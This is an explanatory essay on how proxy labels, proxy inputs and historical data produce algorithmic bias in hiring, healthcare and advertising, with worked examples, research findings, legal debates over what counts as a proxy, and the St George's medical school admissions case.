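# Proxy variables and historical data as sources of algorithmic bias in hiring, healthcare and advertising

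## How a prediction model is trained, and what a proxy is

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats social groups, such as women and men or Black and white patients. Much of it starts in the data. Employers, hospitals and advertising platforms use prediction models, which are programs fitted to records of past cases, to help decide whom to interview, treat or show an ad. These models learn to predict what people recorded, which may differ from what the organisation wants to know, and the gap may be larger for one group than for another.

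Three cases, from hiring, healthcare and advertising, come up again and again in discussions of the problem.

Starting in 2014, a team at Amazon built software that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, Reuters reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). The team trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, according to anonymous sources.

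US health systems use a commercial risk score to choose patients for "care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studies such a score using its inputs, its outputs and data on the patients' later health, a combination researchers can rarely get.

An advertiser on Facebook selects an audience, and Facebook then chooses who in that audience sees the ad. This second step is called ad delivery. Ali, Korolova and colleagues bought hundreds of ads, some for jobs and housing, to study ad delivery from outside Facebook (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019).

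### From records to a decision

The healthcare score is the best documented of these systems. Its training data had a row for each patient, containing inputs and a label. The inputs are the information the model may use to make its prediction, and the label is the recorded quantity it learns to predict. The inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs, all from one year's insurance claims. The developers left race out. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

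Software then searches for a rule f that turns the inputs x into a number close to the label y′. A "loss function" defines closeness by setting a penalty for each wrong prediction. A common penalty is the squared difference, (f(x) − y′)², and the software adjusts f to make the average penalty over the training records as small as it can. Given enough records and a flexible enough rule, f(x) ends up near the average label among people whose inputs are x. For example, if past patients with a certain mix of age, diagnoses and prescriptions went on to cost $6,000 on average, the prediction for the next patient with that mix is about $6,000.

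Developers normally hold back some of the records and measure the rule's errors on them. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes this routine stage by stage. But the held-back records have the same kind of label as the rest, so testing a cost model on them only measures how well it predicts cost.

The prediction, or score, still has to be turned into a decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest method, a threshold τ, where the answer is yes for anyone whose score exceeds τ and no for everyone else. The health system in Obermeyer's study used two cutoffs. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk went straight onto the list for the programme, and for patients above the 55th, a doctor received their data and a prompt to consider enrolling them. One of Dastin's sources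 said that people at Amazon hoped to feed in 100 résumés and hire the top five, which is a cutoff by rank. Ad platforms have no fixed cutoff and instead run an auction among the ads aimed at a user each time that user has a free ad slot. An ad with a lower bid can win if the platform predicts that the user will find it more relevant.

### Target and label

The target is what the decision-maker wants to know. In the hospital's case, that was which patients needed care. The target is easy to confuse with the label because authors use the words differently. Barocas and Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), call the outcome of interest the "target variable", while *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase for the label.

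| Case | Target | Label | Some inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's résumé scores | Who would do the job well | Not reported; commentators usually assume past hiring decisions | About 50,000 terms from past résumés |
| Healthcare risk score | Who needs care | Next year's medical cost | Diagnoses, medications, past costs |
| Facebook ad delivery | Who would want to see the ad | Clicks and other recorded responses | Users' past behaviour and interests |

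The distinction between a target and its proxy hardly matters for a spam filter, since people roughly agree on which messages are spam and can label them. The targets of most social decisions are harder to label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe from targets that could be measured with enough effort. Actual offending can't be observed, because police forces record arrests and many crimes don't lead to one. A patient's need for care can be measured, but only through a detailed assessment that few hospitals carry out on everyone.

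Sometimes the target is also vague. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) points out that success in a job is ambiguous, and Obermeyer's team says that health has no single precise measure. Cost, however, is recorded in dollars in insurance claims.

Even a well-defined outcome is missing from the data for people who were rejected earlier. An employer sees the job performance of only the people it hired, and a bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This problem, called selective labels, distorts both training and testing. Liu and colleagues cite research that found that evaluating a lending model on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

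### Two things called "proxy"

When the target is missing, developers train the model on a stand-in, called a proxy label. For example, medical cost is a proxy label for need. Suresh and Guttag mention another medical example, in which the pain medication a doctor prescribes stands in for the pain the patient feels.

Every proxy label is wrong about some people, but that alone need not disadvantage anyone. If the errors are random and affect everybody alike, they largely cancel out given enough data. They become harmful when people with the same target value get different labels depending on their group, which is called label bias. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of a city where poorer employees live far from the centre and travel further to work. If their employer used punctuality as its label for a good employee, every late train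 would count against them, even if they worked well.

A proxy input is an input that reveals a protected attribute, such as race or sex, without naming it. The word "women's" on a résumé, as in "women's chess club captain", is a proxy input for sex, and so is a first name. A combination of inputs, such as a person's browsing history, can also reveal a protected attribute even when no single input reveals much.

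Deleting the protected attribute, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", does little because other inputs act as proxies for it. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and used a standard commercial tool to convert the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts into long lists of numbers. They gave the model no field for gender, but it could still predict an applicant's self-reported gender from the numbers with an AUC of 99.6%. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man; coin-tossing would give 50%.) This is unsurprising, since letters of recommendation are full of "he" and "she". Ceccon and colleagues ran a similar check on datasets that fairness researchers often use, and their results ranged from 68%, for ethnicity in employment data, to 99.8%, for gender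 in medical images of the chest.

Some inputs both mismeasure what they stand for and act as a proxy for a protected trait. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "days worked in the past three years" as a measure of job stability. Maternity leave lowers the count, so the count understates some women's stability and also hints at which people are women.

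The two kinds of proxy do the most harm together, because a model can predict a biased label more accurately by distinguishing between the groups, and proxy inputs make that possible.

### One hiring file, several possible faults

Suppose a firm trains a model on 200 past applicants, 100 men and 100 women. Its managers had rated 40 of the men and 30 of the women suitable, and the rest unsuitable.

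The same counts in the file could result from label bias or historical bias. The managers may have underrated ten of 40 women who were in fact suitable, which would be label bias. Or they may have judged everyone correctly, and fewer women had the skills because a training college had spent years turning women away. That would be historical bias, a disparity in past decisions or conditions that is accurately recorded in the data.

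Telling the explanations apart therefore requires information from outside the file. The method in *ProbLog4Fairness* corrects for label bias during training, but someone has to supply the mislabelling rate, either from knowledge of the field or from a small set of cases that have both the biased label and a trustworthy one. If the software must estimate that rate and the prediction rule together, more than one answer fits the data equally well, and some of them are biased.

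Now suppose the file held 100 men and five women. Even with flawless ratings, the model might do badly on women, because five cases are too few to learn from. Collecting more records of women helps with this fault, called an unrepresentative sample, but not with the other two. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented engineers. One has a smile detector that often misses women's smiles, and she fixes it by adding photographs of women. Her colleague has a model trained on human ratings of job candidates. He adds many more women to his data, but the model behaves exactly as before.

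Ceccon and colleagues tested something close to this on real data. They deliberately damaged training sets, either by removing records of the disadvantaged group or by changing some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable, then tested the models on undamaged records. They measured the gap between the groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of deserving people whom the model marks as positive.

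In Adult, a standard dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000, the gap between men and women started at 0.08. Removing every woman from the training data raised it to 0.21. Relabeling one in five high-earning women as low earners had the same effect, and relabeling all of them raised the gap to 0.55. For the chest images, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.06 when the researchers removed all the women, and to 0.48 when they changed all the women's positive labels to negative. In most of the other datasets, removing the group barely changed the gap.

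That is decent evidence that people blame a shortage of records too much and bad labels too little. But the researchers injected the bias themselves and treated the original labels as the truth. That is a generous assumption for a dataset like COMPAS, where the label is whether a defendant was arrested again, a proxy for reoffending. Also, leaving a group out does little harm only where a rule learned from everyone else happens to suit that group.

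### An accurate record of an unfair world

Historical bias is hard to deal with because there is no error to correct. Kusner and Loftus gave an example in a 2020 comment in *Nature*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. A lender grants loans to people who have repaid earlier ones. Some employers discriminate against people with disabilities, who then have less income and more trouble repaying. The lender wants to predict who will repay, and it has accurate records of who did, so the label matches the target. Disabled applicants are still less likely to get loans because employers discriminated against them.

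Researchers disagree about whether to call this bias. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) reserves the word for systematic errors, which excludes a real and properly measured difference between groups, however unfair it may be. Suresh and Guttag put historical bias first on their list of sources of harm and describe it as a concern about values. The narrower definition has the practical advantage of separating problems that have different remedies, since better measurement can reduce label bias but won't help the disabled borrower.

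The remedy is less clear. Kusner and Loftus suggest building a causal model, a map of which factors influence which, and using it to estimate how people would have repaid had employers treated them fairly. They concede that many causal models can fit the same data, so the estimate depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. If the lender acts on the estimate, somebody also has to cover any unpaid loans, because borrowers repay from the incomes they actually have. Deciding what to do is much easier when little money is at stake. For example, in 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women than before.

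Whether a label is biased depends on what the model is meant to predict. A firm's record of whom it hired is an unbiased label for predicting its managers' hiring decisions, but it may be badly biased as a label for finding able people.

### Measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed many tests of whether a model treats groups fairly. Common requirements include equal rates of favourable decisions, equal error rates, and a ban on using protected attributes as inputs (Goel and Nyarko, 2023). Calibration is the other common standard.

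- Calibration means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to.
- Equal selection rates mean that the same share of each group clears the cutoff.
- Equal error rates mean that, among people with the same actual outcome, the model is wrong equally often in each group.

These generally cannot all hold when the groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome being predicted. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration is compatible with a version of equal error rates only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes the same conflict for false positives and false negatives. Calibration can also conflict with equal selection rates. In the imaginary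 firm, calibrated scores would average 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women, so a single cutoff would usually select a larger share of the men.

The conflict became public in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Its defenders showed that it was well calibrated, but its errors still fell unequally on Black and white defendants, as its critics had shown.

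All of these measures compare the scores with an outcome, which is nearly always the label. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues that comparing a model's performance across groups does not directly address whether it predicts what it is supposed to predict. A model could be perfectly calibrated to the managers' ratings even if those ratings undervalued women. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked the healthcare score's calibration against both the patients' costs and their health.

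## How bias in the label reaches the scores

How much of a label's bias reaches a model's scores depends on the model's inputs, and a few lines of algebra show why.

Write each label as the target plus an error: y′ = y + e. A well-trained model's score is close to the average label among people with the same inputs x, written E[y′ | x]. Averages add, so

E[y′ | x] = E[y | x] + E[e | x].

The first term on the right is the best possible estimate of the target from the inputs. The second is the average label error among people with those inputs.

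Now suppose the label is too low by d for everyone in group B and correct for everyone in group A. Then

E[e | x] = −d × P(B | x),

where P(B | x) is the share of people with inputs x who belong to group B. If that share is 30%, everyone with those inputs gets a score 0.3d too low, including the members of group A. So the bias passes through to the extent that the inputs reveal the group. If they reveal it perfectly, group B's scores fall by the whole of d and group A's don't fall at all. If they reveal nothing, everyone's score falls by the same amount.

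Isley and colleagues prove a version of this result for many kinds of model, assuming that the error depends only on the group. Real errors can depend on other factors. In the punctuality example, the error depends on how far an employee lives from the office, so a model that has home addresses will learn it directly, whether or not it can infer anyone's group.

### Two groups with the same needs

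Imagine two equally large groups of patients with the same needs. Care costs $2,000 per condition in group A and $1,500 in group B, perhaps because group B has worse access to doctors. A model predicts cost from inputs that include the number of conditions. For a patient with four conditions, care costs $8,000 in group A and $6,000 in group B, so the difference, d, is $2,000.

If the other inputs reveal the group, people with four conditions score $8,000 in one group and $6,000 in the other. If those inputs reveal nothing about the group, everyone with four conditions scores $7,000.

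Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the only other input is whether a patient lives in the north or the south of the city, and that 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B in the south. Northerners with four conditions cost 0.8 × $8,000 + 0.2 × $6,000 = $7,600 on average, and southerners cost $6,400, so those are the two possible scores. Group A then averages 0.8 × $7,600 + 0.2 × $6,400 = $7,360 and group B averages $6,640, a gap of $720.

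For a single proxy input that matches the group with probability p, the gap is d(2p − 1)². The scores for north and south differ by d(2p − 1), or $1,200, and the shares of the two groups living in the north differ by 2p − 1, or 60 percentage points. The gap is their product, $1,200 × 0.6 = $720.

Because of the square, a weak proxy input produces only a small gap by itself. An input that matches the group 60% of the time produces a gap of $80, while one that matches 90% of the time produces $1,280. But several weak proxies together can produce a large gap. Three inputs that each match the group 80% of the time, and are otherwise unrelated, produce a gap of about $1,320. Five such inputs produce about $1,620, four-fifths of the original bias.

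The bias also affects individuals in odd ways. With the single north–south input, a patient from group B who lives in the north scores $7,600, while a patient from group A who lives in the south scores $6,400, though both have four conditions.

When the hospital uses a cutoff, these gaps can affect who gets enrolled. Suppose it enrols everyone who scores at least $8,000. If the inputs reveal the group, patients in group A qualify with four conditions, while patients in group B need six. If the inputs reveal nothing about the group, everyone needs five.

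The model whose inputs reveal the group predicts these patients' costs exactly, while the model without that information is off by $1,000 for every patient with four conditions. A developer who compared only prediction errors would therefore choose the wrong model, the one that makes patients in group B wait until they have six conditions.

### "Biased records, therefore a biased model"

Five premises, each of which can fail, underlie the common argument that a model trained on the records of biased decision-makers must be biased too.

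1. Past decision-makers treated one group worse than equally deserving members of the other. Unequal outcomes in the records don't establish this, since the groups may have differed in the target.
2. This treatment lowered the group's labels. It may instead have determined which people have a label at all.
3. The model reproduces the average label for each set of inputs. Developers can prevent this by correcting for the error during training, if they know roughly how large it is.
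4. The inputs reveal the group. If they don't, the error spreads over both groups, as in the $7,000 scores.
5. The organisation applies one cutoff to everybody. Separate cutoffs could undo the gap, but US law treats that as acting on the protected attribute and demands a strong justification.

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) showed that when bias affects who gets into the data, a model can favour the group that people discriminated against, and that it favours this group more the worse the discrimination was. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

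In a hypothetical example, applicants with identical résumés would each produce from 1 to 10 units a day if hired, with each number equally likely and an average of 5.5 regardless of race. A manager can judge an applicant's future output perfectly in an interview, but nobody records the interview. The manager hires white applicants who would produce at least 5 units and Black applicants who would produce at least 8. A firm then trains a model on the résumés and on race, or on inputs that reveal race. The model's scores depend on which label the firm chooses.

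| Label | Score for white applicants | Score for Black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily output, hired people only | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Whether the manager hired the person | 60% | 30% |
| Daily output, counted as zero for anyone not hired | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The Black employees in the data had to clear a higher bar, so they are unusually good, and the model predicts that Black applicants in general will be just as good. With either of the other labels, the model reproduces the manager's prejudice. Rambachan and Roth prove that all three patterns hold generally under their assumptions.

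Rambachan and Roth also tried it on police data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which recorded over four million stops and more than 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some of the searches from the record to imitate officers with varying degrees of bias against Black pedestrians, then trained models on what remained. The officer's stated reason for the stop stood in for the unrecorded interview. As bias in the searches increased, fewer Black people landed in the riskier half of the predictions if the label was whether a search had found contraband, but more did if the label was whether a search had taken place.

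This is a real counterexample to the folk wisdom, but it needs particular conditions. The decision-maker must see something that the data lack, and must hold one group to a different standard while judging individuals accurately. A manager who misjudges people because of a stereotype may produce different results. The outcome must also be free of bias, which is doubtful if the same manager writes the performance reviews. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software commonly train their models on the human decision, in which case the folk wisdom is right.

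Bias reversal is not accurate either. In the example, the model overestimates everybody, Black applicants most of all, so a firm that relied on it would hire many people who performed worse than their scores predicted. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that a firm does better with the model that reverses the prejudice when prejudice in the original decisions is below a certain level, and with the model that copies it when prejudice is above that level.

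The same logic applies to affirmative action. If a college deliberately accepts weaker unrecorded qualities in applicants from some groups, a model trained on its students' grades may learn to give members of those groups lower scores.

### Deleting the protected attribute

Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs does not necessarily keep a biased label from affecting the scores. A model can treat two groups differently only if it can distinguish between them, but it can still do so without the protected attribute if other inputs act as proxies for it.

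The first step is correct. The algebra shows that if P(B | x) is the same for everyone, the error lowers all the scores equally. But the remaining inputs usually still reveal the group, as the five weak proxies together did in the worked example.

Deleting the group variable does work when the remaining inputs are unrelated to the group. Baumann and four co-authors built artificial datasets from equations, which let them switch different kinds of bias on and off. In one dataset, a bank's records understated how reliably women repay loans, because clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines. The other inputs were unrelated to sex, so deleting sex removed the bias completely. Most of the more sophisticated corrections failed on this dataset because they equalised error rates, which they could calculate only from the biased label.

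Their college admissions data gave the opposite result. When unequal treatment had left one group with fewer skills and therefore lower SAT scores, removing the group variable had no effect, because the SAT scores used as inputs already contained this historical bias.

In another version, the groups were equally skilled but the SAT understated the skills of one of them. A model that had the group as an input could correct for this. For example, if the test understated a group's ability by 50 points, the model could add them back. Removing that input prevented the correction and made the model less accurate and also less fair, by every measure the researchers used.

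Adriaensen and colleagues ran similar simulations with known amounts of label bias. Deletion generally brought the groups' average scores together, but the resulting model was less accurate on the true labels than one trained with an explicit correction. A possible reason appears in the worked example, where deletion gives everyone with four conditions a score of $7,000. This is fine if the hospital ranks its patients and takes the sickest. But if it uses a fixed cutoff of $7,500, the patients in group A lose their places and those in group B still don't qualify.

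Adriaensen's team then made the true labels differ between the groups. Deletion still equalised the scores, even though they should now have differed. The team gives the example of a bank that uses an applicant's place of residence. People in a poor district may really be less likely to repay, and the staff who labelled the data may also have stereotyped the ethnic group that lives there. A correction can separate these two effects if there is a decent estimate of the bias, but deletion can't.

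The researchers also used a dataset on 856 students in which annotators, primed to underrate boys, had guessed who would pass an exam. The real exam results were also available, so the researchers could check the models against both. Deletion and the other standard methods seemed to do better than the explicit correction when checked against the annotators' guesses, but the correction did better when checked against the real results.

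Rambachan and Roth conclude that letting a model use race may sometimes reduce racial discrimination. They point out that if a model can reconstruct race from other inputs, deleting race changes nothing, and bias reversal still happens. If the model can only partly reconstruct race, deleting it can widen or narrow the gap between the groups.

### Strong and weak proxy inputs in real datasets

Ceccon and colleagues provide the best evidence that proxy inputs carry label bias. The table shows their figures for how well the other inputs predict the group, alongside the gaps in the true positive rate in their experiments with changed labels.

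| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for predicting the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, one in five changed | Gap, all changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest images, gender | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 98.9% | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime rates, ethnicity | 98.5% | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult (income), gender | 93.5% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 89.5% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
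| German credit, age | 79.4% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 69.4% | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 68.2% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

In the four comparisons with an AUC above 90%, the final gap was at least 0.48. In the two with an AUC below 70%, even changing every favourable label made no statistically significant difference.

The bad labels still did harm in those two. In the employment data, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell as well. The model had no information about whose labels had changed, so it gave everybody lower scores, like the model that gives all patients $7,000.

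Eight comparisons aren't many, and the datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment within one dataset at a time. They removed the input most closely correlated with the protected attribute, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining inputs predicted the group no better than chance. The fewer proxies were left, the less the changed labels widened the gap. They report this result for gender in Adult and for ethnicity in the employment data. The effect was larger in Adult, which started with stronger proxies. This experiment is more convincing than the table because the people and the labels stay the same throughout.

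Another of their results follows from the same mechanism. In six of the eight comparisons with one in five favourable labels changed, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of the training data than when it was included. A model can't learn from bad labels that aren't in its training data. Most of these differences were small compared with their margins of error, so this is weak support for leaving any group out, but it does suggest that adding records with bad labels is a poor way to help a group.

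### Text embeddings and scoring by rubric

Proxy inputs are hardest to remove from text. Isley and colleagues predicted the gender of applicants to a master's programme from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. No single number in an embedding corresponds to anything a person could inspect and delete.

To see how much label bias embeddings let through, the team treated admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They raised each man's score by a random amount averaging b points and lowered each woman's in the same way, for values of b from 0 to 2.5, then trained models on the altered scores.

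They measured the resulting bias with an automated version of a classic experiment, in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Language models wrote a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns, titles and details such as fraternity membership. The bias is the average difference in score between the two versions.

Algebraically, this difference should grow by 2b times the change in the apparent probability that the applicant is male. Rewriting changed that probability by 0.91 on average, so about 91% of the injected bias should reach the scores. The measured bias broadly followed this prediction. When the researchers simulated admitting the top-scoring 20%, the share of women fell steeply as b rose and was close to zero at b = 2.5. The admitted class also got worse, as measured by the officers' original scores, because less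 qualified men replaced more qualified women.

Even with no injected bias, the model scored the male versions about 0.64 points lower, give or take 0.56. Isley's team suspects that the officers valued something more common among women, such as a record of public service, and that the embeddings missed it, so gender served as a stand-in. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it can occur even when the labels are fair.

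The team tried three common remedies before proposing its own.

Redaction means removing signs of gender from the documents beforehand, for instance by replacing "he" with "they". Amazon's engineers reportedly did something similar when they edited their software to treat particular terms as neutral. After redaction, a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.3%. The usual test for bias, which swaps names and pronouns, finds none in redacted applications because the male and female versions are identical, even though the model may still inherit bias through subtler patterns in the text.

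Orthogonalisation adjusts the embeddings until they are statistically unrelated to gender. This pushes the model towards admitting men and women in proportion to how many of each apply, even if one group is better qualified. The admitted class scored lower than the class admitted using the rubric described below.

The last remedy, averaging the scores of the male and female versions of each application, also backfired. It cancelled the model's slight preference for women, which had been making up for the missing information, and so penalised women who deserved their places.

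Isley and colleagues propose starting with nothing and adding only what matters for the decision, rather than starting with everything and removing gender. With the admissions staff, they drew up a rubric of 396 items, including coursework, grades, work experience and the content of the letters. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each item, and they then trained a simple model on those scores.

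The rubric items predicted gender with an AUC of only 61.7%, and the swap test showed almost no bias at any level of b. Of the methods tested, the rubric also produced the admitted classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. The embedding models predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric model did, but the original scores less accurately. Adding the embeddings to the rubric made its predictions of the original scores worse. When the label is biased, extra inputs can do harm because they help the model predict the error.

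The results are impressive, but the test suited the method, because the scores treated as correct came from admissions officers and the rubric listed what those same officers look for. A good rubric would be harder to write for a job where nobody can say what makes people succeed. The data also come from one programme, and the researchers say building the rubric took a lot of time and expertise.

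A biased label can still distort the weight of a legitimate item on a rubric. The team simulated labels that favoured graduates in economics, business and engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model passed the swap test and still admitted a more balanced class than the embedding model. But the quality of the class fell as the favouritism grew, because the rubric included degree subject.

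### When an input counts as a proxy

So far, a proxy has meant any input that reveals the group. Nearly every input does so to some degree, so removing them all would leave a model with little information. Lawyers and philosophers look for a narrower definition, because calling something a proxy usually implies that people shouldn't use it. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious", although zip codes, income and prior arrests are standard examples.

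Many inputs are both relevant to a decision and closely tied to a group. For example, postcodes may help a bank predict who will default, but they may also reveal skin colour. Barocas and Selbst, quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, call this "redundant encoding" because membership of the group is already encoded in other data. They argue that withholding such inputs often removes information with a demonstrable bearing on the decision, and that the only sure way to avoid systematically disadvantaging a group is to make all decisions less accurate.

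*The State of AI Ethics Report* (January 2021) summarises an example from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson. Women make up a much smaller share of published authors in philosophy than of philosophers, so a hiring committee that counts publications puts women at a disadvantage, but it's unclear what the committee could use instead. Johnson calls the general difficulty the proxy problem, and argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that this kind of bias can emerge from seemingly innocuous ways of processing information, without programmers deliberately introducing it.

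The accuracy lost by removing a correlated input is a strong reason to keep it when the label is trustworthy. It is a much weaker reason when the label is biased, because the input may only have helped the model predict the bias. In Isley's experiment, the model with fewer inputs predicted the label less accurately but the target more accurately.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) offers a definition that separates the two situations. As the legal scholar Deborah Hellman summarises it, an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. The paper gives the example of a life insurer that may not use genetic information, but whose model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members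 tend to carry the gene for the disease, so the insurer is getting the forbidden information indirectly.

The definition has two advantages. First, it requires no evidence about motives. Prince and Schwarcz stress that this matters because a firm may discriminate by proxy without realising it, noticing only that a neutral-looking rule works. Second, a statistician can test for it by adding the protected attribute to the analysis and seeing whether the input still improves the prediction. The north–south input in the worked example fails this test, because the address adds no information once the patient's group is known.

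Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, objects that Prince and Schwarcz's definition of a proxy excludes the example most people think of first. A bank's model has no data on race but uses zip codes, and so it disproportionately refuses loans to Black and Latino applicants. Zip codes would still predict repayment after controlling for race, because they also correlate with wealth and income, so the definition doesn't count them as a proxy for race.

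A historical definition handles the zip code better. Hellman once proposed, and later criticised, the view that an input is a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute because of past discrimination or injustice. Johnson defends a similar view, in which a chain of causes must start with discrimination against the group and end with the input picking out the people it does. She doesn't require the input to correlate with the group today. These views explain why a zip code seems worse than a random correlate of race, because using it continues a past injustice. But they probably don't cover the Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease would want to support each other even in a perfectly just society.

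Under US constitutional law, whether a criterion is a proxy depends on the intention behind it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs, at a time when nearly 98% of veterans were men. The Court upheld the law because, in its view, a preference for veterans is a proxy for sex only if legislators chose it in order to favour men. This fits the original US meaning of "proxy discrimination", which, according to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), referred to people who chose a criterion because of its link with a group. A test based on intention also gives decision-makers a rule they can follow, since they know their own reasons but can't know every correlation in their data.

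However, this test detects very little when applied to prediction models, because the training software has no intentions and a developer who only asks for accurate predictions hasn't chosen a proxy on purpose.

The intentional test doesn't favour one political side. In July 2025 the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria such as "lived experience" are unlawful if they function as proxies and the organisation intends them to help or harm a protected group. By that standard, a university that prefers first-generation students in order to admit more minority applicants could be acting unlawfully. Fagan likewise says in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* that the misuse of proxies cuts across political views on affirmative action.

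Computer scientists have mostly settled for criteria they can measure. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires an input to correlate with the protected group and to causally influence the model's output. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* similarly distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. The causal condition is useful because an input that reveals the group does no harm if the model doesn't use it. But the two conditions don't settle whether using an input is wrong, because a relevant qualification that is more common among men would meet both.

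Hellman thinks that no definition based on statistics alone could settle what counts as a proxy. She argues that calling an input a proxy for race means saying that we should treat its use as we would treat the use of race. Whether we should depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects race, and people disagree about both. That seems right as an explanation of why the argument continues, but it is less help to a developer who has to decide whether to keep postcodes. For that decision, Prince and Schwarcz's test is the most practical of the candidates, provided that people apply it with the label in mind.

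The same résumé entry can be a proxy or a legitimate predictor, depending on the label. Suppose managers underrated women, and a model learns from their ratings. Attendance at a women's college may then predict low ratings only because the graduates are women, which makes it a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. Now suppose the label measures performance fairly, and the college teaches its students well. Attendance will then predict good performance even after controlling for sex, so it is a legitimate predictor under the same definition.

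## Hiring: learning from past selection decisions

### The admissions program at St George's

Geoffrey Franglen was vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of the staff who read its applications. In the 1970s the school received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected three-quarters of them without an interview, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. About 70% of the people it interviewed got an offer, so the first reading mattered most. Franglen thought the reading took too long and hoped a computer would be more consistent than his colleagues, so he wrote a program to do it.

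Franglen studied how the staff graded applications and adjusted his program until it gave similar grades. In 1979 the school had both the program and the selection panel grade its applicants, and the two agreed 90–95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. Franglen wrote the rules himself, whereas modern software fits them automatically, but he still used the panel's grades as the label. The 1979 trial only compared the program with the panel, so it didn't test whether the panel was choosing the right people.

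The national application form had no question about race, so the school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, later described in a blog post how this came out. A junior administrator, William Evans, had raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep them confidential, partly so that Collier wouldn't hear of them. In November 1986 Collier happened to pass Evans's open door while Evans was entering applications. He asked Evans to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19, enough for an interview. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian at Collier's request, the score became 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the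 15 and three points in IEEE Spectrum's account, although in Collier's account a higher score was worse.

Franglen came into the room during this, and Collier told him that the program was illegal. "It used to be worse," Franglen replied.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination and published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school had accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, 1988). As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. If interviewed, about 40 of them would have received offers at the school's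 usual rate. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected existing bias. That is probably close to the truth, but a 90–95% match can't prove it, because the remaining disagreements might have favoured one group.

St George's also admitted more ethnic minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The editorial described this as worrying because it raised questions about what the other schools were doing. Collier could see what the program did after a few minutes at a screen, whereas a panel that quietly marks applicants down leaves little evidence. The Commission criticised the staff because many of them did not know what the program contained. It also recommended that the national application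 form include a question about race, because without that information nobody could compare the racial makeup of a school's applicants with that of the students it admitted.

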